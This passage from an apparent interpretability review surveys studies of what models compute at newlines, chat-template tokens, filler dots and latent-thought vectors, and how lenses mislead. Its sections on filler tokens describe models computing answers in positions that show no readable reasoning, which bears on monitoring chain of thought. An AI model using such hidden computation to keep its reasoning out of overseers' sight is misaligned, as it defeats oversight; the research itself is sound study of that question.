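Rhyming poetry allows a more specific test, because the end of one line limits which words can end the next. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents candidate rhyme words at the newline before it writes the second line. They found these representations with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses sparse features to describe what the feed-forward blocks compute. By suppressing the features for the planned word at the newline and adding those for another word, they could change how the line ended. The same edit had no effect at other positions.

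Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether open models do the same. They gave Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second. They trained linear probes to predict the second rhyme word from earlier states. On average, that word came eight tokens after the newline. In the largest model of each family, probes at the newline did much better than probes at the first few tokens of the second line. In general text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline using only word frequencies.

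The advantage of the newline grew with model size. In Gemma-3, the largest accuracy gap between probes at the newline and at the next position rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the gap was not clearly different from zero.

Patching the newline, however, had a large effect in only one of the three models. Ma and Rui replaced the newline's state in one layer with the state from a line with a different rhyme, then checked which rhyme the model used. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line ended with the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, peaking at layer 33. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same edit had almost no effect in any layer. Those models changed their rhyme only when the researchers patched the state at the last word of the first line. All three models hold rhyme information at the newline,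 but only Gemma-3-27B appears to use it.

Ma and Rui suggest that the other models' newlines may hold the information simply because they attend strongly to the word before them. The estimate for Gemma is also imprecise. It is based on five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and its 95% confidence interval is 48% to 78%. Still, the difference between the models is large, and adding steering vectors instead of copying states gave the same result for all three. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change rhymes in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. According to Ma and Rui, that study also traced the effect to the last word in most of those models.

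In Gemma-3-27B, the last word's influence drops at about layer 30, just as the newline's rises. To find the attention heads that move the information, Ma and Rui ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word. The top three put 95% to 99% of their attention there, yet patching all three had almost no effect. Patching the top five produced the other rhyme in 46% of samples. When the researchers isolated the path from the last word through these five heads, the rate was 57%, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state.

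"Planning" may be too strong a word for what Gemma does. The patches show that the newline carries information about the rhyme, but this could be just the sound of "fright" rather than the specific word "night". The Claude result is stronger evidence of planning because its features stood for particular words.

### Why the models disagree

Neither model family nor size explains the disagreement. Gemma 2B was unaffected by the swapped full stop, while Gemma-3-27B depended on the newline. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B but didn't use its newline. In the few-shot experiment, Gemma 3 4B scored 86% on three datasets with only template tokens visible and 18% with only content words visible, much like the Llama models. But when Bai and colleagues hid only the template tokens, Gemma still scored 81%, while Llama 2 7B fell from 70.7% to 37.9% on all six datasets. Either the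 template tokens or the stopwords were apparently enough for Gemma.

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with longer context windows may rely less on punctuation. Their own table doesn't fit this well, since Gemma responded less than DeepSeek but is listed with a shorter window (8,000 tokens versus 16,000). They also suggest that Gemma differs because its developers trained it to imitate a larger model. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it covers three models that also differ in size, architecture and fine-tuning method.

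Whether these tokens store content may depend more on the task than on the model. A model answering a question about Harry can look up "Harry" and "tall" directly, so a stored summary helps little. To classify a new item, a model has to combine information from four examples, and reading that information from a few repeated template tokens is easier than searching every sentence. This is speculative, because each study used a different task. Running the full-stop swap, the few-shot masking and the newline patch on the same set of models would show how much of the disagreement remains.

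### Chat templates

Chat tuning gives a model a new set of delimiters, and its effects appear to be concentrated there. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder. This is an SAE that describes the states of two models with one shared set of latents. Each latent has the same strength, f_j, in both models but a separate direction in each:

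h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

h_chat ≈ Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

If a latent has almost no length in the base model, only the chat model needs it. The researchers score this on a scale from 0 to 1:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A latent with length 1 in the chat model and 0.05 in the base model scores 0.975, while one with equal lengths scores 0.5. Latents scoring above 0.9 count as chat-only. The usual training method wrongly put many latents in this group, because its penalty on active latents can shrink the base-model direction to zero even when the base model represents the concept. Minder and colleagues largely fixed this by limiting the number of active latents instead.

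With the improved crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens. Other chat-only latents responded to harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own experiences. One was almost four times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?" A lens might show only a newline or a chat marker at the end of such a question, even though the model has just computed how to respond.

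To test whether the template positions matter, the researchers fed the base model's middle-layer states into the later layers of the chat model, then restored the chat model's own states at the template tokens only. Across 512 conversations, they measured the KL divergence between these predictions and the chat model's normal ones, which is zero if the predictions are identical. Excluding the first token of each response, the divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over tokens two through ten.

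For comparison, the researchers left the base states in place everywhere and added the more chat-specific half of the latents they had selected. This closed 50% of the gap to the chat model over the same nine tokens. Restoring the template positions closed as much of the gap or slightly more, so a few delimiters account for a large part of the difference in how the two models begin a reply. A substantial gap remained, which means chat tuning also changes other positions.

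The experiment doesn't prove that the template tokens store the user's request. Little in the base model's training would have taught it what chat markers mean, so its states there may be especially unsuitable for the chat model, and replacing them could help for that reason alone. A more direct test would copy the template states from one request to another within the chat model and check which request it answers. Minder and colleagues do cite related evidence that refusals depend on information gathered at template tokens.

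*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by some of the same researchers, found little trace of chat tuning in unrelated text. The concentration at template tokens may also explain this result, since that text contained none.

### Template tokens in image generators

The most striking attention figures come from diffusion transformers, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, Qwen-Image, in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*. Qwen-Image uses a language model to encode the user's prompt inside a chat template. The image generator receives the language model's states for the prompt words and the five template tokens that follow them, including the end-of-turn marker. Image and text positions then attend to each other in both directions, unlike in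 a language model.

On 553 short prompts, with about eight content tokens each, the five template tokens received 76% of the attention from image positions to text. On longer prompts, with about 82 content tokens, that share fell to 29%, although each template token still received roughly seven times as much attention as a content token. Most of the image positions' attention went to other image positions. On the short prompts, 19% went to the template tokens and 5% to the prompt's content.

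When the template tokens enter the generator, they contain very little information about the prompt. Li and colleagues replaced one prompt's template states with another's, and the image still showed the object from the first prompt. They also averaged the template states of 100 prompts and used the average for 40 other prompts. The median similarity to the original image was 0.99, although a few images lost the object.

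The researchers argue that the template tokens acquire the object's identity inside the generator and hold it for later layers. They tested this by blocking attention from the template tokens to either the prompt or the image. An apple still looked like an apple when they blocked attention to the prompt, but blocking attention to the image made it disappear within the first two blocks of layers. They conclude that the content passes from the prompt to the image positions in the first block, and from there to the template tokens in the second.

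Other tests support only part of this account. When Li and colleagues copied the template tokens' attention vectors from a run on "A banana" into a run on "An apple", the image changed drastically after a fraction of the layers. But it never became a banana, and drifted towards the generic portrait the model produces for an empty prompt. The template tokens are clearly needed to keep the apple, but if they alone stored the object's identity, the copy should have produced a banana. Li and colleagues accept that the prompt tokens, and especially the image positions, carry part of it. They did turn the apple into a banana by replacing about 18% of the attention heads, starting with those that attend least to the prompt, but that edit also changed the image positions.

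They also removed 288 of the 1,440 heads during the last 80% of the denoising steps and measured how often the images matched the prompts:

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1% |
| Those that attend most to the prompt's content | 75.5% |
| Those that attend most to the template tokens | 69.6% |
| Random selection | 51.3% |

Removing heads that attend to the template did more damage than removing heads that attend to the prompt, which fits the researchers' account. But removing random heads did far more damage than removing either group, probably because many of the random heads assemble the image itself. So the heads that attend most to the template were less important than average for getting the image right, at least in the later steps.

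## Do filler tokens and latent-thought vectors compute anything?

Full stops, newlines and chat markers serve a purpose in the text. Researchers also add positions that mean nothing to a reader, to find out whether a model can use the extra positions. The simplest are filler tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. Others are latent-thought vectors, hidden states that a model feeds back to itself instead of writing out its reasoning. A lens may decode either kind as a dot, a marker or an unrelated word, so they are a good test of whether a model can compute anything at a position that looks empty.

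### What extra dots can add

Written reasoning, known as chain of thought, gives a model more sequential steps, because each token it writes becomes new input for the first layer. Filler dots can't add sequential steps this way, because they are the same whatever the model has computed and so can't carry a result from the last layer at one position to the first layer at the next. But each dot gives the model an extra position where it can work on one part of a problem in parallel with other parts.

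*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) used a task called 3SUM to test whether filler tokens compute anything. The model receives a list of short digit vectors and decides whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, ignoring tens. For example, (1, 5), (7, 5) and (2, 0) qualify because they add up to (10, 10). A list of 12 vectors contains 220 possible triples. The model can divide the work among filler dots, using each dot to add up one pair and the next layer to check whether a third vector completes the triple. At the answer position, it can then check whether any dot found a match.

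The researchers trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch. On lists of 12 three-digit vectors, it reached 100% accuracy with dots. Without dots it reached 66%, which the researchers describe as near-random, despite training for five times as many steps. On lists of six, it learned the task with or without dots. In a second task, matching pairs of vectors, accuracy was 94% with filler, 79% without it and 95% with written reasoning.

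They also tested whether the states at the dots contained useful results. They froze all but the last attention layer of a model trained on lists of 14 vectors, then retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. The model reached 98% accuracy with 60% of the original 184 dots, or about 110, which is enough for each of the 91 pairs of vectors to have its own dot.

Models needed special training data to learn to use the dots. Half the examples had to contain written reasoning that listed the pair sums, which a model can compute independently of each other. Models trained only on dots did no better than models without filler. When each written step depended on the previous one, only one of nine training runs produced a model that benefited from filler. Earlier tests had also found no benefit in Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks, so Pfau and colleagues thought language models of the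 time were unlikely to gain from filler.

### Numbers ranked below the dots

Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied the logit lens to a model of the same size, trained on 3SUM with lists of seven. In the first two layers, the top tokens were mostly numbers from the problem and its worked solution. Dots began to appear at layer 3 and dominated at layer 4, the final layer, though the second-ranked token there was often a number from the solution. Bharadwaj suggests that the model works out the steps in early layers and then overwrites them with the filler it has to output.

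Ranking a dot first is correct here because the next token is a dot. This is similar to the result for the poems in which a newline ranked first while the J-lens could recover a planned rhyme.

However, the numbers may not be traces of hidden work. Half of the training examples had written reasoning where the others had dots, so the second-ranked token may be the next token in the written format. Bharadwaj's method for recovering the reasoning doesn't rule this out, because it replaces each dot with the best-ranked other token and feeds that token back, which lets the model write out a solution as it did in training. The written solutions were also of the step-by-step kind that usually failed to teach filler use in Pfau and colleagues' experiments. In addition, a list of seven is barely longer than the lists that could be solved without filler. Patching the states at the dots would show whether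 the answer depends on them, but the study didn't do this.

### Larger models without filler training

More recent models can benefit from filler without special training. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on competition maths problems that it had to answer without written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer. Redwood Research also found large gains for the most capable models on questions that require combining two or three facts.

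Two studies from July 2026 extended these tests to many more models. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models arithmetic problems with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Their tasks included adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and solving a chain of equations. The table shows some of the results:

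| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Chain of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Chain of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Adding two facts | 27.3% | 35.6% | Brauer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Adding two facts | 21.1% | 24.1% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% | Baherwani and colleagues |
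| Gemini 3 Flash | Nested arithmetic | 51.0% | 61.7% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| GLM-5 | Four-digit multiplication | 42.2% | 39.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |

The table leaves out the largest gain that Baherwani and colleagues report, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic. That model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its outputs despite instructions not to. The researchers discarded those outputs, so they probably measured the gain on the easier problems.

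The benefit is far from general. *Think Fast* (2026) found that filler had almost no effect when results from many benchmarks were combined, although repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models. The choice of tasks may explain much of the difference, because Brauer and colleagues chose problems for their clear intermediate results, and an average over many benchmarks can hide gains on a few of them.

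Filler can also change how a model responds without helping it compute. When the filler was a list of animal names, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model abandoned the short answer format and produced long outputs. Filler placed before the question gave little or no benefit in either study, as expected if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, since tokens before the question can't attend to it.

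### What the filler positions contain

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to every dot and looked only at number tokens. When DeepSeek V3 added the numbers from two facts, the first number was easiest to read at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had apparently recalled the numbers but failed to add them. With a J-lens, all three values were most readable at the same layers and positions.

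The full token lists also contained formatting tokens. To remove them, the researchers subtracted each token's average probability at the same layer and position across all questions. Suppose a newline gets 40% on every question, while "74" gets 5% on one question and 0.1% on average. After the subtraction, the newline scores 0 and "74" scores 4.9 percentage points on that question. The correction can also remove useful tokens when the filler consists of numbers.

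They then summed the corrected scores over the dots and the upper half of the layers. When a question added one fact to a given number, that fact was among the top two numbers in 85% of the correctly answered examples. When there were two facts, both were in the top two in 35% of examples for DeepSeek V3 and 74% for Kimi K2.

A language model that saw the top 50 tokens, but not the question, named both numbers in 82% of DeepSeek V3's examples. It inferred some of these numbers, presumably from the names of the chemical elements, which were also in the list. When the researchers replaced the two correct numbers in the list with random ones, the model still named both correct numbers 39% of the time.

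To test whether the model uses these states, Brauer and colleagues replaced the keys and values at the filler positions, which later tokens read through attention, with those from a second question that had the same arithmetic but a different fact. With 100 dots, the second question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11, and the model gave it in 13% of cases. In the equations task, the second question's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The model gave it in only 6% of cases, although the model's answer changed in 35%, so most changes disrupted the original answer without producing the second question's answer. Full replacement would be hard to achieve because the original question is still in the prompt.

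The most convincing evidence that the model uses the dots in this task, and that the lens shows which ones, comes from copying only some of them. Copying the whole filler region between questions that differed in the first of two facts raised the other question's answer by 70 ranks. Copying only the 12 positions where the lens often showed that fact raised it by 65 ranks, while copying the remaining 41 raised it by 12. The number of positions edited can't explain this difference, since the second group was more than three times as large.

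Baherwani and colleagues got less clear results from Qwen3-235B. On a task of counting variables in code, animal names helped more than Fibonacci numbers as filler. Replacing the states at the Fibonacci tokens with those from the animal names recovered over 90% of the difference when done in layers 0 to 30, about half at layer 50, and none from layer 70 onward. As in other patching experiments, success in the earliest layers means little. The decline suggests that the relevant information had already reached the answer position by the late layers.

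They also found a case in which filler helped even though the filler positions carried no information about the question. On multiplication without worked examples, counting from 1 upward raised Qwen's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they stopped the filler from attending to anything before it, accuracy was still 60.7%. The filler may have helped by changing what the answer position attends to, or by moving that position further from the question. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model computes anything at the filler positions. Researchers would have to use patching to test for that separately on each task.

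### Feeding a hidden vector back

Latent-thought models do give a model more steps in sequence. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied the two designs in the title's question that researchers use most often as test cases, Coconut and CODI. If h is the final-layer state at one position, the next input is:

ordinary model: the vector of the token chosen from softmax(W_U norm(h))

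Coconut: h

CODI: g(h), where g is a small trained network

A special token starts the latent reasoning, and another switches the model back to text after a fixed number of vectors, usually six. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so with six latent vectors a calculation can pass through up to 84 layers in sequence (7 × 12) before the model gives the first token of its answer, compared with only 12 without them.

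Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning, then replaces the written steps with latent vectors, one after another, until no written steps are left. CODI trains a single model to reason both in writing and in latent vectors, and pushes its state at a key token in latent mode towards the corresponding state in written mode. The model never converts a latent vector into a token, so a lens shows what it would probably have written at that point if it had been producing text.

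### Intermediate results in CODI

Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (2025), trained a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B and gave it three-step word problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and each member then recruits 2 more. The first step gives 8, the second gives 16 new recruits, and the answer is 24. Using the logit lens, they could clearly read 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. Most of the other vectors decoded to low-probability tokens with no obvious meaning.

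The researchers then replaced one vector at a time with an average from other problems. Replacing the third or fifth vector lowered accuracy only when those problems had a different intermediate result. At the other positions, neither kind of average affected accuracy. When the researchers replaced the fifth vector with one for a different second step, the model usually didn't switch to the answer that fitted the new value, but it did so much more often than after a random replacement.

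They also averaged away the numbers in the prompt, after which the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact model. Vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well. This suggests that these vectors mainly contribute the intermediate results.

The latent vectors raised accuracy, compared with direct answers from the same trained model, by 4.9 points on the maths benchmark GSM8k and by 15.6 points on MultiArith, a set of simpler arithmetic problems. They made no difference on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

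Later exploratory work on this CODI model used tuned lenses trained on individual latent positions. A lens trained on the first vector gave the word "Convert", apparently even for the prompt "Name a mammal that can fly". "Convert" could plausibly begin a written maths solution, but it is irrelevant to that prompt. This could be an artefact of the lens, because a tuned lens trained at a single position can learn to favour the words that usually fit there. A lens trained only on the fifth vector likewise produced "therefore" at several other positions.

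Nobody appears to have ablated the "Convert" direction. The closest evidence comes from patching, where replacing the first vector with an average from other problems didn't affect accuracy. The model therefore doesn't need whatever makes one word problem's first vector different from another's. It could still need "Convert" as a constant, as LLaMA2 needs its massive activations. A researcher could test this by removing the "Convert" direction from the first vector and comparing the effect with that of a random change of the same size.

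### The dispute over placeholders

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) concludes that Coconut's latent vectors are uninterpretable placeholders. Its evidence comes from steering experiments, which alter either the written reasoning or the latent vectors, and from tests of whether the models rely on shortcuts. By contrast, where the latent vectors are necessary, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could read the expected reasoning from them in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems.

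The tasks probably explain a large part of this disagreement. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B on three datasets, then ended the latent reasoning early to see whether the answers changed. The models rarely needed any of their latent vectors on two logic datasets, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, but they needed at least some on GSM8k-Aug, a set of arithmetic problems.

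Coconut's apparent advantage on logic problems disappeared when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a single model to answer both with and without latent vectors. With GPT-2 Small, Coconut had scored 98% on ProsQA, compared with 76% for a model trained to answer directly, but the Coconut model had also learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's result also counts against the theory that Coconut solves these problems by searching many paths at once in its latent vectors.

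For the arithmetic problems, the researchers looked at the ten highest-ranked tokens at each latent vector and checked whether they contained all the steps of a correct solution. In one problem, someone solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The Coconut version of GPT-2 Small had these tokens at four of its latent positions:

| Position | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
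| Latent 0 | ### | 3 | 10 |
| Latent 1 | 30 | -20 | 20 |
| Latent 3 | ### | 5 | 8 |
| Latent 4 | 40 | 7.0 | 44 |

This model writes the marker "###" before its final answer. At latents 0 and 3, "###" ranks above the numbers the model has to multiply, and the products 30 and 40 rank first at the positions that follow. A list of only the top token at each position would make latents 0 and 3 look like placeholders.

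The 93% figure applies only to this model, and it counts numbers from the question as readable even if they aren't among the latent vector's top tokens. Without this allowance, the figure falls to 65%. For the other three models, it falls from 65–71% to 8–17%, because their vectors mostly contain the results of steps, not the numbers that go into them. As a control, the researchers searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length and found one at most 8% of the time.

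They also changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result of each step changed as expected. For the Coconut version of GPT-2 Small, they could confirm a complete solution in 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such tests, and in 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rates were much lower for incorrect answers. This shows that the vectors change with the calculation. The evidence that such a model uses the vectors comes from stopping the reasoning early and from the patching experiments on CODI.

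The share of confirmed solutions was up to 49 percentage points lower when Coconut used Llama-3.2-1B instead of GPT-2 Small, so results from one Coconut model may not apply to another.

The steering experiments may also have tested the wrong property. In an example from *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, the edit makes a probe less likely to classify an instruction as malicious. That edit could have little effect on a vector that stores the number 30, even if the model needs that vector to compute a sum. Running both kinds of test on the same Coconut models, with arithmetic and logic problems, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

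All the readable latent vectors come from small models that learned from written solutions, which may be why a lens can decode them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect lenses to work less well on models that learn latent reasoning with less exposure to written language, for example during pretraining.

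## Which interpretability conclusions can this distort, and what guards against it?

Researchers can wrongly conclude that a state is empty because its top token is a marker, like the "###" in Coconut's lists, or that a readable word is a step in the model's reasoning. Similar mistakes can lead them to misname a feature or discard an odd token that matters.

### When nothing readable appears

Function vectors offer a way to test whether an unreadable state is an empty one. A function vector makes a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without any worked examples in the prompt. To build one, a researcher runs the model on prompts with examples and on prompts without them, and subtracts the average states at the last position:

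v = average of h (with examples) − average of h (without examples)

Adding a multiple of v to the state of a new prompt should then make the model perform the task.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built such vectors for 12 tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The tasks included naming capitals, forming plurals and spelling words backwards. Nadaf expected the vectors to fail wherever the logit lens couldn't find the answer. To check, Nadaf compared two numbers for each of the 72 combinations of task and model. One was the accuracy with the function vector added. The other was how often the logit lens ranked the answer in its top ten at the best layer, in states without the vector. The table counts the combinations in which each number exceeded 10%:

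| | Function vector works | Function vector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

The vectors worked in 10 of the 11 combinations where the lens found nothing. In the most striking case, the base Llama model named the right capital 88% of the time with the vector, while the lens's accuracy never exceeded 5.6%.

The vectors themselves also decode to junk. For past tenses, plurals and Spanish translations, vectors with over 90% accuracy had top tokens such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average, at most 3.5% of their top 50 tokens were correct answers. This shows that a vector can control what a model does even when its top tokens are meaningless. However, Nadaf picked the best layer and strength for each vector, with strengths up to five times the original, so the result doesn't show that the model normally relies on the same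 direction.

The ten combinations in the table are weaker evidence than they look. The lens's best score for capitals, 5.6%, came from layer 32, the model's last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's actual output. The model therefore rarely had the expected token among its ten most likely next tokens, so the low score doesn't show that the lens missed an answer the model was about to give.

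The two numbers also measure different things. An answer with the function vector counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in a few generated tokens, but with the lens the right word must be the next token. If a model continues "The capital of France is" with "the city of Paris", the answer is correct only under the first criterion. When the task is to name a word's first letter, the right letter could even appear by chance in three tokens of text.

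Nadaf then tried stronger decoders. A simplified tuned lens recovered only 1 of 14 unreadable combinations (the paper counts 14 for this test but 10 in the table above). This lens can rescale each entry of the state and add a constant, but it can't move content from one entry to another. In the toy state (6, 0, 2), the content is in an entry that the unembedding ignores, so rescaling that entry wouldn't change the content word's score. The test therefore doesn't rule out drift between layers.

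A small neural network trained to predict the answer from the state did better, recovering 5 of the 10. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, its top ten guesses included the answer 91% of the time, compared with 8% for the logit lens. As a control, Nadaf trained an identical network on shuffled answers. This control was essential for the task of naming an object's colour. The real network scored 82% to 88% on that task, but the one trained on shuffled answers scored 88% to 99%, because ten guesses cover most of the common colours.

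The other five combinations stayed unreadable, but each task had fewer than 100 inputs, and the network was tested on inputs it hadn't seen in training. More data might well make some of these combinations readable. A decoder's failure shows only that this decoder, with this training, found nothing. Zahedi and colleagues copied whole states in Gemma, so they could show that a word was present beneath an HTML tag without decoding it.

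### Does a model that decodes to English think in English?

In 2024, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama-2 models lists of French words with their Chinese translations. One list ended with "fleur", and the model correctly continued with "花", Chinese for "flower", but the logit lens decoded the English word "flower" in the intermediate layers. The same pattern appeared in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle, and that of the Chinese word overtook it near the end.

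Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers work with concepts that belong to no particular language but lie closer to English words than to others. This would be unsurprising, since about 90% of the model's training data was English. A press article quoted in their paper makes the stronger claim that the model thinks in English and translates at the last moment. The logit lens can't separate the two accounts, because it has to decode every state as an item in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary has no items for concepts independent of language.

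Whether the English words appear also depends on the choice of lens. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output. If an intermediate state corresponded to "flower", the tuned lens would learn to turn it into "花".

They also measured how evenly the logit lens spread probability across tokens. In the first half of the layers, the entropy was around 14 bits, close to the maximum of about 15 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. About 16,000 equally likely tokens would give the same entropy, so even the top-ranked token in these layers has very little probability.

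*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that English tokens may also score higher simply because their rows in the unembedding matrix are longer. Suppose a state points equally well towards "flower" and "花", and "花" scores 10. If the row for "flower" is 20% longer, "flower" scores 12, which makes it about seven times as likely as "花". The review still says that models probably represent things in English by default, based on the J-lens experiments with Claude, and suggests that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

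Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested the idea with patching, mainly in the base version of Gemma 3 4B. They looked for texts that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the same position in the failing prompt. The positions matched because both prompts ended with the colon after the target language's name.

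Their controls separate a text's content from its language. Besides the state from the same text, they copied one from a different text and the average over all texts. They also tried adding the average difference between successful and failing prompts. The table shows results for 980 cases in which the successful prompt asked for English. The numbers are gains in chrF++, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, here the English one:

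| What the researchers put in | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| State from the same text | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| State from a different text | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average state | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Average difference, added | 6.7 | 29.4 |

At layer 16, copying a state from the wrong text worked exactly as well as copying one from the right text, so the copy switched the language without bringing in any content. Copying began to transfer content one layer later. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, copying the state from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying from a different question never got far above the 25% expected from guessing. Switching to a particular language other than English began to work only at around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

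This order fits a default towards English better than an internal translator. If the model first composed an English sentence and then translated it, the English signal should appear with the content, but here it appeared earlier. But the experiment doesn't show that the model passes through English on its way to Chinese, because every successful prompt in the table explicitly asked for English. A more direct test would remove the English direction from the middle layers while the model translates from French to Chinese. If the Chinese output got worse than it did after an equally large random change, the translation would depend partly on English.

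Some models visibly translate. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents that can call a translation tool. Without the tool, their behaviour was less consistent across languages, and the drop was roughly proportional to how much they had used it. This is good evidence about the steps an agent writes down, but it can't show what the agent's hidden states represent.

Other recent work uses the logit lens more cautiously. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, applies it only to the last ten layers and doesn't treat the results as direct causal evidence. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compares English tokens with all others combined, because Japanese and Chinese share too many characters to tell apart. When the top token is made of shared characters, it doesn't identify a language, so it can't show which language the model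 is thinking in.

### Naming a feature by the tokens it promotes

A quick way to name an SAE latent is to multiply its direction by the unembedding matrix and see which tokens it promotes most. As with hidden states, this always produces a list, even when the latent barely promotes any token. If one latent raises its top token's logit by 4 and another by 0.04, the first multiplies that token's odds by about 55 and the second by about 1.04, but the two lists look equally meaningful.

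A researcher who looked only at the top tokens of the nullspace latents in Gemma 2 2B might label them "glitch tokens" or delete them as noise, but some of these latents affect how certain the model's prediction is. Reporting the size of the score changes alongside the tokens, and comparing these changes with those from random directions of the same length, would show that the token list is a poor guide.

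Naming a latent after the inputs that activate it can also mislead. Nadaf cites a 2025 study by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who found that latents with a clear input pattern rarely have an equally clear effect on the output. A good description should therefore cover both when the latent is active and what changes when someone edits it.

Qian and Scherrer found a similar mismatch. The early switch to English behaved like a single direction, but no set of SAE latents reproduced it. The later distinction between related languages appeared in a few latents, yet editing the state at the last prompt token didn't change the language. If one of these latents were labelled "Norwegian" on this evidence, the label could correctly describe when the latent is active but still be wrong about what it controls at that position. The SAE also fails to reconstruct part of each state, and its latents miss whatever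 that part contains.

Language models now do much of this naming, which adds another risk. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that describes what attention heads and feed-forward blocks do. These are model components rather than SAE latents, but the agent uses familiar evidence: logit-lens lists, patching results and attention patterns. Its descriptions of six circuits that researchers had already analysed seemed competitive with the published ones.

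The researchers then mixed scrambled results into the evidence for one circuit, which GPT-2 small uses for the task with Mary and John. The descriptions barely got worse until more than 70% of the evidence was scrambled. Claude may have recovered the pattern from the unscrambled results, but it had also memorised the published analysis and could list many of the heads and their roles without being shown any evidence. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the labeller used the readout, particularly for well-known models.

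Published human labels aren't a reliable standard either. One head in Pythia-160M was labeled a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

As an alternative, they swapped weights between pairs of heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Two heads that do the same job should be interchangeable. The same idea could work for a latent with junk top tokens. A researcher would write down when the latent should be active and how removing it should change the output, then check both predictions on new texts. A label such as "promotes glitch tokens" would quickly fail if removing the latent mainly made the model more certain.

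### Odd tokens that turn out to matter

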